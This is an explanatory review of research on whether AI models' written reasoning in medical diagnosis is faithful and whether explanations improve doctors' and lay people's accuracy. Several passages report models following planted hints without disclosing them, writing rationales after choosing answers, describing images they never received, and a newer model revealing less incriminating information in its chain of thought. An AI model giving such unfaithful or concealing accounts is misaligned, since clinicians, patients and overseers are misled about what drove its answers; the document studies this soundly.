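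Young then ran the test on 12 openly available models, using 498 questions. The share of influential hints that each model mentioned ranged from 40% to 90%. A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' preliminary reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers, so a doctor who saw only the final answer would usually not learn about the hint. These figures are approximate because different ways of deciding whether a text acknowledges a hint gave overall rates up to 13 percentage points apart.

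In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that written reasoning that leaves out a hint may be incomplete rather than false, since any short text omits most of what a model computed. They asked small models the same hinted questions many times. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. Extra attempts made little difference when the hint was a label in the question's hidden data or a black square beside an option. They also found that a hint can influence the answer by changing the model's written reasoning, even if that reasoning never mentions the hint. For example, a suggestion of pneumonia might lead a model to write more about the patient's cough, which might then lead it to answer "pneumonia".

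The objection is fair, so the hint test cannot show that everything in the text is false. But a doctor normally reads one account, not 16, and that account may omit the influence that should have made the doctor doubt the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary test questions without planted hints, though less of it in models trained to reason at length.

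The hint test detects only one of the three kinds of unfaithfulness that Davies and Bearman (2026) describe in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. In the first, the model justifies an answer it has already reached. In the second, the model needs the extra computation that writing allows, but the words describe something else. In the third, the choice of words carries information that a human reader cannot see. Researchers can look for the second kind by altering the text, and for the third by rewording it, then checking whether the answer changes.

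None of the three leading American developers publishes a full set of these tests. According to Davies and Bearman, Anthropic still finds some unfaithful reasoning in its recent models, though less in the more powerful ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company's newer model is less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in its chain of thought.

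### Wrong hints on medical questions

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave three leading models of 2025 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. They then asked the same questions again, adding to each a claim that a particular wrong option was correct.

| Model | Correct without a hint | Correct with a wrong hint | Chose the wrong hinted option | Mentioned the wrong hint |
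|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 92% | 27% | 74% | Almost never |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 86% | 17% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% | 15% | 85% | Almost never |

Claude mentioned the hint about half the time but still followed most of the wrong hints. The researchers searched for mentions by keyword, so they may have missed subtle ones. The hints were also unusually blunt, and a model might reasonably trust someone who says which answer is correct. Even so, a doctor who typed "probably viral" into a request could receive a well-written argument for a viral diagnosis, with no sign that the remark had influenced it.

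In another experiment, Afolabi and colleagues required the models to support each step of their reasoning with an exact quotation from the question. They then blanked out one quoted passage at a time and asked the question again. The answer changed only about 10% of the time, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the models often wrote their reasons after choosing an answer.

This result is weaker evidence than the hint test. When one clue is removed, the remaining clues may be enough for a diagnosis, just as they may be when one part of an image is hidden. For example, one question describes a six-month-old boy with repeated bacterial infections, silver hair, light skin and large vacuoles (bubble-like spaces) in his white blood cells. These signs point to Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare inherited disease. A paediatrician might well make the same diagnosis without knowing about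 the silver hair.

Afolabi and colleagues also report that blanking out a passage corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than it made right answers wrong. But ChatGPT had initially answered only eight questions wrong, so its correction rate is based on very few cases. Overall accuracy fell slightly for all three models.

Few other studies test this in medicine. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models*, an October 2026 review, calls faithfulness the clearest gap in the available tests and says this experiment comes closest to filling it. The review notes that the experiment covers only multiple-choice questions. Doctors usually don't give a model a list of options to choose from.

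### Right answers with wrong descriptions

Written reasoning about a medical image may also describe things that are not in the image. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine*, gave an early image-reading model, GPT-4V, 207 picture quizzes from a medical journal. It answered 81.6% correctly, compared with 77.8% for doctors working without reference books. But 35.5% of its correct answers included flawed reasoning. It misdescribed the image in 27.2% of correct answers and got the medical knowledge wrong in 8.9%. In one case, it correctly diagnosed malignant syphilis but did not recognise that two lesions photographed from different angles came from the same disease.

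Jin and colleagues assessed whether the written reasoning was sound, so their 35.5% figure does not measure how often it misrepresented the way the model reached its answer. A model could misread an image, describe its misreading accurately and still choose the right answer because of other evidence.

The nine doctors who judged the reasoning could see the journal's official explanations, which a doctor with a real patient does not have. Each covered a different specialty, and those who had answered more of the questions correctly tended to find more flaws. Nine doctors are too few to establish a pattern, but the doctors who most need a model's help may be the least able to find mistakes in its reasoning.

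Later studies removed the images altogether. *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* (Felizzi, Riccomi and colleagues, 2025) used 60 Italian medical exam questions that seemed to require an image and replaced each image with a blank. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 27.9 percentage points, largely because it refused to answer. The other three models lost only 2.4 to 8.5 points. Given a blank instead of a chest X-ray, GPT-5-mini still described regularly spaced objects on the surface of the body and correctly answered that they were electrodes.

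*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) asked models questions about images without supplying the images. The models tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time on average. When Gemini 3 Pro was repeatedly asked to diagnose a missing skin photograph, melanoma was among its most common answers. If a photograph of a mole failed to upload, a dermatologist could therefore get a diagnosis of melanoma and a description of the mole from a model that had received no image.

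Asadi and colleagues could not see any difference between the reasoning models wrote with an image and without one. They also trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays. It learned patterns in the wording of the questions, which let it beat radiologists by an average of more than ten percentage points on new questions from the same collection. Its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the official ones.

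A model that can answer without an image may still use one, just as a doctor may guess a fracture from the patient's story and then see it on the X-ray. But the model's description of the image is poor evidence that it did so. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that medical models made claims about the image in 68% to 74% of their responses. In the worst case, 61% of a model's responses with such claims gave an answer that did not depend on the image.

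### When the answer depends on the text

Some written reasoning affects the answer. Bhowal and Mahanta (2026), in *Position, Not Provenance*, tested this on two open medical models, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma. They changed one clinical detail in a model's written reasoning about a scan, such as "right" to "left", so that a different answer should follow. They then inserted the altered text as if the model had just written it and let the model finish its answer.

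LLaVA-Med gave the answer that followed from the altered text 73.5% of the time, and MedGemma did so 61.6% of the time. Both were least likely to follow the text when the change swapped left and right. When the researchers presented the same text as outside evidence, the figures fell to 33.3% for LLaVA-Med and 55.9% for MedGemma. How researchers insert the text can therefore greatly change how faithful a model appears.

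In most of these cases, the answer depended on the written reasoning. But the experiment doesn't show that the reasoning depended on the scan. When Bhowal and Mahanta replaced the scan with a plain grey image, both models relied on the text even more. A model could invent a finding and then base its diagnosis on it. The text would then correctly show what led to the diagnosis but misdescribe the patient.

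The text reveals more when a model cannot do the task without writing down the intermediate steps. Suppose a patient's blood is too acidic, and a model subtracts the chloride and bicarbonate levels from the sodium level:

140 − 100 − 10 = 30.

Suppose a model subtracts a patient's chloride and bicarbonate levels from their sodium level and writes down the result, called the anion gap, as 30. The normal range is about 8 to 12, so the model concludes that the blood contains an additional acid, such as lactic acid. If the model needs to write down the 30 to reach the diagnosis, the number is part of its reasoning. Researchers could test this by changing the 30 to 10 and seeing whether the diagnosis changes. A model that immediately recognises a familiar disease doesn't need to write any reasons first.

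More capable models need to write down fewer steps. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra can complete a much wider range of tasks without any chain of thought. A doctor therefore can't assume that a model needed the steps it wrote, even for a problem a person would have to work through on paper.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, make a broader case for written explanations. They argue that a faithful explanation should help a reader predict how the model will answer similar questions. They gave 18 models short descriptions of people, including patients who might have heart disease or diabetes, and collected each model's answer and explanation. Five other language models then predicted its answer for a similar person who differed in at most a few respects, first without the explanation and then with it. The measure is

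gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If predictions were 70% accurate without the explanation and 79% accurate with it, the gain would be 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, or 30%. The actual gains were between 11% and 37%. A model's own explanations also improved predictions more than other models' explanations of the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that the explanations contain some information about the particular model, not only general knowledge about, say, heart disease.

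But even the best explanations achieved less than half of the possible improvement, and 5% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. The predictors were language models, so the study does not show how well a doctor could predict a model's answers from the same text.

### What a doctor can check

Suppose a model diagnoses the boy with silver hair and writes the following rationale.

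| Sentence in the rationale | Can the doctor check it? |
|---|---|
| The boy has been in hospital several times with bacterial infections. | Yes, in his record |
| His hair is silver and his skin is light. | Yes, by looking at him |
| His white blood cells contain large vacuoles. | Yes, if someone trained to read the slide looks at it |
| These signs together suggest Chediak-Higashi syndrome. | Yes, in the medical literature |
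| Leukocyte adhesion deficiency, another immune disease, would not explain the silver hair. | Yes, in the medical literature |
| The silver hair decided between the two diseases. | Not by reading. Someone could remove the hair from the description and run the model again, but the other signs might be enough to produce the same answer. |
| The diagnosis is 95% certain. | Not from this case. Someone would have to count how often the model is right when it gives that figure. |

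If the first five sentences are true, the doctor has good reasons to suspect the syndrome and order a genetic test, even if the model copied the diagnosis from a website. The doctor should also look for evidence the rationale leaves out, because a rationale can be true in every sentence and still omit a test result that contradicts the diagnosis. Some doctors can't check every sentence. A family doctor who has never used a dermatoscope, for example, can't confirm that a mole has an irregular pigment network, and has to ask a dermatologist or rely on the model's past accuracy.

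Even a sound argument does not tell the doctor whether the model provides an independent second opinion. Suppose a referring doctor's diagnoses are right 70% of the time, and a model with Claude's scores in the hint experiment agrees with one of them. Suppose also that there are five possible diagnoses, that the model's mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong ones, and that it doesn't tend to make the same mistakes as the doctor. If the model has not seen the referral, its agreement raises the chance that the diagnosis is right to

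(0.7 × 0.86) / (0.7 × 0.86 + 0.3 × 0.035) ≈ 98%.

If the model has seen the referral and treats it like one of the hints, it will agree with every correct diagnosis and 80% of the wrong ones. Its agreement then raises the chance only to

0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8) ≈ 74%.

The written argument could be the same in both cases. A doctor who wants an independent opinion should therefore remove the suspected diagnosis from everything the model receives, including the referral letter.

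## Do explanations improve the diagnoses that doctors and lay people make?

A doctor can check much of a written argument against the patient's record, but may skip the check or miss a mistake. To measure whether explanations help, researchers give people cases with known diagnoses. Some people see only a model's output, and others see the same output with an explanation. The researchers then compare how many diagnoses each group gets right.

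Suppose a model is right about a share *a* of the cases. If *R* is people's accuracy on those cases and *W* is their accuracy on the rest, their overall accuracy is

*aR* + (1 − *a*)*W*.

An explanation that only makes people follow the model more often raises *R* and lowers *W*. If the model is right 80% of the time, a 5-point rise in *R* and a 10-point fall in *W* would raise overall accuracy by 2 points, even though people caught fewer of the model's errors. An explanation that helps people judge the output should raise one without lowering the other. The most informative experiments therefore include wrong outputs on purpose and report those results separately.

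### Heat maps and a biased model

Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 US hospital clinicians written cases of patients with sudden breathing failure, along with chest X-rays. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They diagnosed some cases alone, some with a sound model and some with a deliberately biased one, such as a model that reported pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. The experiment was partly meant to test whether heat maps would expose the bias, so the researchers randomly chose which clinicians saw them.

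| Help | Change from unaided accuracy of 73.0%, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Sound model, output only | +2.9 |
| Sound model with heat map | +4.4 |
| Biased model, output only | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 |

The biased model lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 11 points. Heat maps recovered only about 2 of those points, a difference that could be due to chance. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. Even with a 7.2-point improvement, clinicians would have done worse than with no model.

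These figures imply that a hospital could lose accuracy by using a model without knowing whether it is sound or biased in this way. If its clinicians see only the model's output, the hospital should expect a net loss once the chance of bias exceeds 2.9/(2.9 + 11.3), or 20%. If they also see heat maps, the threshold rises to 33%. Both thresholds are rough because they treat small estimated effects as exact. The hospital would avoid the entire loss by finding the bias before anyone used the model.

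Heat maps have not protected specialists from wrong advice either. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions about mammograms. Heat maps, with or without numerical ratings, did not make the radiologists less likely to follow wrong suggestions. The researchers had designed these explanations by hand, so faulty explanation software was not the cause. In an eye-tracking study by Nagendran and colleagues, doctors paid no more attention to explanations when the model's advice was unsafe, which may be one reason.

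### Written reasons for radiologists

Written reasons take less interpretation than a heat map, so they may be easier to check. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 101 US radiologists who had 13.6 years of experience on average. Each diagnosed 20 cases from a quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case had a short description and at least one CT or MRI image, and the radiologists typed their own diagnosis instead of choosing from a list.

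One group worked without help. The others received output from GPT-4, which newer language models have since surpassed. They saw either a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a chain of thought leading to a single diagnosis.

| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no help, in points (95% CI) | Correct diagnoses they followed | Wrong diagnoses they followed |
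|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 81% to 90% | 25% to 31% |
| List of five | 65% for the first on the list | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 75% to 88% | 63% to 80% |
| Chain of thought | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 91% to 94% | 30% |

The ranges in the last two columns arise because radiologists responded somewhat differently to correct and flawed explanations.

Radiologists who saw a chain of thought were 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a bare diagnosis (95% CI 0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues think the step-by-step reasoning helped the first group recognise GPT-4's mistakes. Consistent with this, radiologists who saw a list of five diagnoses followed wrong first suggestions at least twice as often as the chain-of-thought group followed wrong diagnoses. A list of five may also look complete, which could discourage people from thinking of a sixth possibility.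 But the results for the bare diagnosis give the theory little support, because radiologists who saw one followed about 30% of wrong diagnoses, roughly the same share as those who saw a chain of thought.

A simpler explanation for part of the gain is that GPT-4 diagnosed more cases correctly when it reasoned step by step, 16 of the 20 instead of 15. If radiologists follow nine in ten correct diagnoses, that extra case could account for up to 4.5 points of the 7.2-point gain.

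Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the two effects. After adjusting for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct, they found that the odds of a right answer were still about 1.7 times as high with the chain of thought as with the diagnosis alone. But the advantage disappeared when they kept only the cases in which GPT-4's output was equally right or equally wrong in every format. In those cases, radiologists were 94.0% accurate with chains of thought and 95.8% accurate with lists. The researchers point out that this method discards the cases in which help made the most difference. It also leaves less data, so a modest effect could have gone unnoticed. The experiment therefore shows that asking GPT-4 for a chain of thought was useful, but it doesn't show that radiologists benefited from reading it.

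Radiologists followed correct diagnoses about as often when the chain of thought contained errors (94%) as when it was sound (91%). Some may have noticed an error and realised that it did not affect the diagnosis. But if most had been checking each step, the errors should have made them at least a little more hesitant.

GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists. Radiologists who were shown its chain of thought rejected between 6% and 9% of its correct diagnoses. Because GPT-4 was right four times as often as it was wrong, they had to correct roughly a third of its wrong diagnoses to match its accuracy, but they corrected fewer. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the radiologists, because a quiz supplies a tidy description and a well-chosen image, while in a hospital someone has to gather the facts first.

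### Written reasons for lay people

Radiologists have the knowledge to dispute a bad argument. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied readers who lack that knowledge by asking 623 lay people to classify photographs of skin as melanoma or a harmless mole. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026 under a different title.

Each person judged 12 photographs, both with and without a model's prediction. The researchers chose the photographs so that the model was right about ten of them. They randomly assigned people to see either just the prediction and the model's confidence, or those plus a heat map, similar images or written reasons. Without help, lay people were right 69.7% of the time. The table shows how much each kind of help raised or lowered accuracy, in percentage points.

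| Help | When the model was right | When the model was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Every kind of explanation increased both the benefit of right predictions and the harm of wrong ones, and written reasons increased both the most. We would expect this if explanations made people follow the model more without helping them judge its predictions. The extra harm from written reasons was only just statistically significant (p = 0.035), and the differences in overall accuracy between the kinds of explanation were not significant.

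Lay people still did best on average with written reasons, because the model was usually right. Compared with a bare prediction, written reasons added 4.8 points when the model was right and cost 6.5 when it was wrong. If those effects stayed the same for other models, written reasons would be the better choice whenever

4.8*a* > 6.5(1 − *a*),

which is true if the model is right more than about 58% of the time. But that average hides who pays for the gain. Out of 100 people with a photograph that the model misjudges, a bare prediction would leave about 15 more with a wrong answer than if they had judged it alone, while written reasons would leave about 21 more.

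The written reasons were so persuasive partly because of how the researchers produced them. One model classified the photograph, and a separate language model, GPT-4V, then explained the classification, so it could justify whichever answer it received. In one example, the first model mistook an unusual but harmless mole for a melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote that one half of the mole did not match the other. According to Xu and colleagues, GPT-4V rarely invented a sign. More often it applied a real criterion to a feature that was faint or only partly present, which a lay person would struggle to dispute.

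Lay people still relied on written explanations when the explanations were poor. Three dermatologists had rated every explanation for how accurate and informative it was. When the model was right, low-rated written explanations improved lay people's accuracy by 11.7 points more than low-rated heat maps did. A vague paragraph still reads like a complete account, so readers don't have to work out what it means as they do with a vague heat map.

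### Were the primary care doctors resilient?

Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care doctors the harder task of typing up to three diagnoses for each photograph in a set covering 34 skin conditions. Without help, the doctors' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, while the model was right about 79% of the time. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) gives the published results: accuracy rose by 25.8 points with a prediction alone and by 17.7 points with written reasons.

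In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an article for MIT News, Zewe writes that clinicians performed best with only a prediction. Their average was highest in that format, but the 8-point gap was not statistically significant. Its p-value in the preprint was 0.27, so a gap at least this large would appear about a quarter of the time if the two formats were equally good.

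Wrong predictions changed the doctors' accuracy by no more than about 2 points, whichever explanation they saw. The researchers conclude that the doctors' expertise protected them from the model's errors. Xu suggested to Zewe that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the model against it, whereas a lay person may use the same explanation to form an opinion.

This is plausible, but the doctors' accuracy is weak evidence for it. An accuracy of 11.5% can fall by at most 11.5 points, whereas the lay people's could fall by nearly 70. A doctor who mistook Lyme disease for ringworm and then switched to the model's wrong diagnosis of eczema would have deferred to the model without becoming less accurate. To measure resilience properly, researchers would have to count how often doctors adopted the model's wrong answer, or use cases that doctors usually get right on their own.

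The researchers also gave the doctors' task to 320 medical students, who are a fairer comparison than lay people. More of the students were "deferential", meaning they were right only when the model was right. But people can meet this definition without deferring to the model. Each participant saw two or three wrong predictions. A doctor who ignored the model and was right 11.5% of the time would have about a 78% chance of getting two such cases wrong and a 69% chance of getting three wrong. The measure reflects how hard people found the task as well as how much they deferred.

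The same problem also affects the study's finding that deferential people did worse before they saw the model's advice. Among lay people, the deferential group started at 65.8% and the rest at 72.5%. Less skilled people would be more likely to count as deferential even if they made up their own minds, though the people who most need help may well be the easiest to mislead.

### Confidence and trust

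In several experiments, explanations affected how people felt more clearly than how accurate they were. In the melanoma study by Chanda and colleagues, explanations raised clinicians' confidence in their diagnoses and their trust in the model, but accuracy barely changed. The follow-up, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, found a small but uneven gain in accuracy. With explanations, 34 of the 76 dermatologists did better, 20 did worse and 22 did equally well.

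Two smaller studies from 2026 also found a larger effect on confidence than on accuracy. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui et al., 2026) tested a system for kidney disease and pregnancy care on 16 clinicians. The system shows how a patient's risk has changed over time and which factors matter most, and it gives a written recommendation. Clinicians who used it felt more confident and found the work less demanding, but their accuracy stayed about the same. Making the work less demanding may be worthwhile in itself. But if confidence rises and accuracy does not, people's confidence becomes a worse guide to whether they are right, unless they were underconfident to begin with.

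The other study was about treatment. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, He, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked eight doctors to set insulin doses for 40 hospital patients, and compared their doses with those a panel of specialists had recommended.

| Help | Average error, in units of insulin | Confidence, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
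| None | 1.14 | 7.18 |
| Model's dose | 1.01 | 7.79 |
| Model's dose with explanation | 0.89 | 8.49 |

Adding the explanation did not significantly improve accuracy over the model's dose alone. All the doctors went through the three stages in the same order, with the same patients and at least a week between stages, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

The extra confidence is harder to interpret because of how the researchers refined these explanations. They added rules that steered the explanations, but not the dosing model, towards medical guidelines. This raised the share of expert-chosen factors that appeared among an explanation's ten most important factors from 58.6% to 80.6%. However, nothing shows that the explanations became more faithful to the model. Doctors tend to trust explanations that match their own reasoning, so these may have increased confidence by matching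 what doctors expected.

He and colleagues then secretly replaced the explanations in ten cases with random ones that contradicted medical knowledge. The benefit shrank and sometimes turned into harm, particularly for junior doctors. These doctors evidently read the explanations. The radiologists in the GPT-4 experiment may have read theirs too, but a language model's mistakes usually sound sensible, unlike random factors.

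Doctors' own opinions are a poor guide to which explanations help. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) surveyed 33 people, mostly doctors and some medical students. 88% agreed that a model should explain its diagnosis, but across all the formats tested, 50% trusted wrong diagnoses. They rated a box drawn around the abnormality together with a written report highest, yet with that format 32% of their diagnoses were wrong and another 20% were partly wrong. The radiologists in the GPT-4 experiment rated all three formats about equally helpful, although their accuracy differed between formats.

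Explanations sometimes make people's confidence a better guide to their accuracy. Among the primary care doctors whom Xu and colleagues studied, confidence had almost no relation to accuracy without help (a correlation of 0.08), but a moderate one with written reasons (0.49). When the model was wrong, written reasons still improved this relation for doctors but weakened it for lay people. A doctor who knows when to feel unsure can order a test or ask a colleague, so better-calibrated confidence could help patients even if the doctor's first diagnosis is no more accurate.

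### What a count of 51 studies shows

Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of models that read medical images. The table counts only the studies that measured each outcome directly.

| Outcome | Studies | Found an improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' understanding | 33 | 25 (76%) |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 (73%) |
| Accuracy of decisions | 34 | 23 (68%) |
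| Resistance to wrong outputs | 6 | 2 (33%) |

The third row counts a tiny improvement the same as a large one, and a study of four people the same as a study of 40, so it doesn't necessarily contradict the weak effects on accuracy described above. About two-thirds of the studies (33) involved ten clinicians or fewer. The reviewers rated about 60% of the studies as having a high risk of bias and only eight as having a low risk. Only four took place in real or nearly real patient care, and none measured whether patients ended up healthier.

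The last row covers only six studies, but its outcome matters most for the error-catching argument. Two of the studies found that explanations made that outcome worse. In one, by Bergomi and colleagues, ten clinicians agreed with 86% of a model's predictions, even though the researchers had deliberately included wrong ones. In the other, by Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak, 28 clinicians diagnosed breast cancer less accurately as the explanations became more detailed. The two studies with good results both used formats designed to make clinicians think before they agreed.

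### Why the results conflict

The conflict arises partly because researchers compare explanations with different things. If they compare an explained output with no help at all, the measured benefit includes that of the output itself. Jin, Fatehi and colleagues (2024) had 35 neurosurgeons grade brain tumours from MRI scans. The surgeons were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with a model's prediction and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. In their review, Ud Din and colleagues list the rise from 82.5% to 88.5% among the positive results, but the prediction accounted for 5.2 of those 6 points, and the heat map's contribution was not statistically significant. Of the decisions that surgeons changed because of the heat map, 31% were changes for the worse or otherwise wrong. In the GPT-4 experiment, the benefit of a chain of thought also falls, from 12.2 points to 7.2, when the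 comparison is with a diagnosis alone.

The model's accuracy matters just as much, and researchers often set it themselves in experiments. Xu and colleagues made 2 of every 12 predictions wrong for lay people, while Wagner and Schlippe made half of them wrong. If the lay people in Xu and colleagues' experiment had seen equal numbers of right and wrong predictions and responded to each kind as before, written reasons would have lowered their accuracy by 3.9 points and a bare prediction would have lowered it by 3.0. The same explanations would then have looked harmful instead of helpful.

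With newer models, following the advice may be better on balance than ignoring it, but wrong advice about skin is still common. The language models that Lynch tested in October 2026 misdiagnosed more than half of the lesions, although these were unusually hard cases, because each had worried a clinician enough to remove it. Someone who sends a chatbot a photograph of a worrying mole may still get a fluent argument for a wrong diagnosis.

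How much explanations help or harm people depends partly on their skill. In the insulin study, junior doctors were significantly more accurate with explanations than alone, but senior doctors were not, and faulty explanations harmed the juniors more. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research by Gaube and colleagues in which less experienced clinicians also benefited most. An experiment with novices and a good model is therefore likely to find a large benefit, while one with experts may find none. A hospital could not use either result to predict how novices would perform with a poor model.

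The kind of explanation can also matter. In a study of chest X-rays by Prinster and colleagues (2024), summarised by Kraft and colleagues, some radiologists saw which features of the patient's own X-ray had influenced the model, and others saw typical examples of the disease. The first group was more accurate and more willing to accept the model's advice, and largely unaware that the explanation had influenced them. This willingness could do harm when the advice is wrong, and the radiologists might not notice that either.

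Ud Din and colleagues rank explanations differently, considering those based on examples more promising than heat maps because comparing cases requires people to think. Their strongest evidence is a randomised study of 118 people by Mertes and colleagues, in which images altered to change the model's answer gave participants better understanding and more trust than two kinds of heat map. But the participants were not medical experts, so the study is weak evidence about clinicians, and more trust is not necessarily an improvement. A study by Cabitza and colleagues provides better support. They gave ten clinicians evidence both for and against a diagnosis, and the clinicians became more accurate and their trust matched the model's reliability better. However, ten people are too few to establish the size of the benefit.

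### Who answers first

A doctor who has already written down a diagnosis has something to compare the model's answer with. Xu and colleagues randomly assigned some participants to judge each photograph before seeing the model's output and others to see the output first. Seeing it first increased the share of deferential lay people by 8.4 percentage points on average, although that could be chance. Among doctors who received written reasons, it increased the share by 19 points. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes this as the weak point in the doctors' resistance to bad advice. The flaw described earlier in the measure of deference matters less here, because random assignment should have made the two groups about equally skilled.

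Yet the order made no significant difference to final accuracy in either group. Early advice can help people when it is right and hurt them when it is wrong, and with a good model the two effects may roughly cancel out. Advice may have less influence in either direction on someone who has already settled on an answer. Spitzer and colleagues, however, cite research in which suggestions improved accuracy only if doctors received them before forming a hypothesis.

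Kraft and colleagues studied eight professionals who look for brief disruptions of sleep in overnight recordings. The professionals sometimes saw a model's marks from the start, and sometimes marked the recording alone and then used the model to review their work. When reviewing, they scored about 30% higher if the model showed which signals it had used and how confident it was than if it showed only its marks. However, the researchers judged them against the same clinical standard used to train the model, so the scoring favored agreement with the model.

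Reviewing afterwards also took longer, and most of the eight preferred to have help from the start. A hospital that wanted its doctors to answer first would have to give them more time, and some would probably dislike it. Software could enforce the order by hiding the output until the doctor has entered a diagnosis. Kraft and colleagues cite work by Buçinca and colleagues in which people often deferred even to wrong suggestions unless the software made them stop and think.

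## What must a doctor know before relying on a model, and what can be left to others?

When software makes doctors give their own answer before seeing the model's, they then have to weigh the two. Several research teams have asked doctors what they would want to know before giving weight to a model's answer.

### What doctors ask for

Many doctors want a model to be accurate before they want it to explain its answers. *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications for computerised interpretation* (Hughes-Noehrer, Channer and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 23 UK clinicians about software that reads electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Most distrusted the software they already had, and some had learned early in their careers to ignore it. Yet most said they would not need to know how a future model reached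 its answer, as long as the model was highly accurate. One emergency doctor wanted to know less, "because we are overwhelmed with so many things."

Hughes-Noehrer and colleagues, however, defined explainability as full comprehension of every step in the algorithm, which few people would want in a busy emergency department. The same clinicians liked pictures that highlighted the parts of the ECG the software had used. They were also imagining a model with guaranteed accuracy, which no real model has. One junior doctor recalled an ECG machine that reported a serious heart attack when the doctor could find no sign of one on the tracing. "I was terrified," the doctor said. Highlighting the part of the tracing the machine had used would at least have shown the doctor where to look.

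In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026) showed 16 staff at an HIV clinic in South Carolina, including four physicians, a mock-up of a model that predicts whether treatment will stop controlling the virus. Here too, one clinician would open the explanation only if the model's risk estimate differed from their own. Others wanted reasons to help them decide what to fix. If homelessness accounted for much of a patient's risk, they could ask a social worker to find housing. But even a faithful explanation shows only how much homelessness raised the model's output, not how much housing would lower the patient's risk. The asthma rule also came from accurate data, but acting on it would have been dangerous.

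Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses who worked in Australian intensive care. The researchers showed them alerts from a model that predicts when a patient will deteriorate, with two explanations for each alert. In one case, the first explanation gave the most weight to the vital sign that had triggered the hospital's alarm, and the second did not list that sign among its three main factors. Participants were not greatly concerned by such differences as long as the alert was right. They used the factors as suggestions about what to examine, and one senior doctor noted that different evidence can support the same conclusion. But every alert in the study was right, so nobody had to decide whether conflicting explanations were a sign of a false alarm.

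Pathologists had broader questions. *Hello AI* (Winter and Wilcox, 2019) describes interviews with 21 pathologists before, during and after they saw a model's diagnoses of prostate cancer. They wanted to know the model's strengths, its limits and what its designers had optimised it to do. They compared this to knowing a colleague's standards before asking for a second opinion. According to Röber and colleagues, they also wanted to know how cautious the model was and what data its developers had used. Caution matters because a diagnosis of cancer is weaker evidence when it comes from a colleague who reports cancer at the slightest doubt. Cai, Winter and colleagues (2021) later found, in *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants*, that introductory material about a model affected how pathologists used it.

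What doctors say they want may not help them. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, asked 86 intensive-care doctors to each prescribe fluid and a drug that raises blood pressure for 16 patients. When a model suggested doses, the doctors' fluid prescriptions differed from those of unaided doctors by an average of 90 millilitres an hour, or 85 when the suggestion came with an explanation. Doctors who rated the explanations as more useful did not follow the explained suggestions more closely, so the ratings did not show how the explanations affected prescriptions. A doctor might find an explanation useful because it gave them a reason to reject the suggestion. The task had no agreed right answer, so the experiment measured how the model influenced prescriptions, not whether it improved them.

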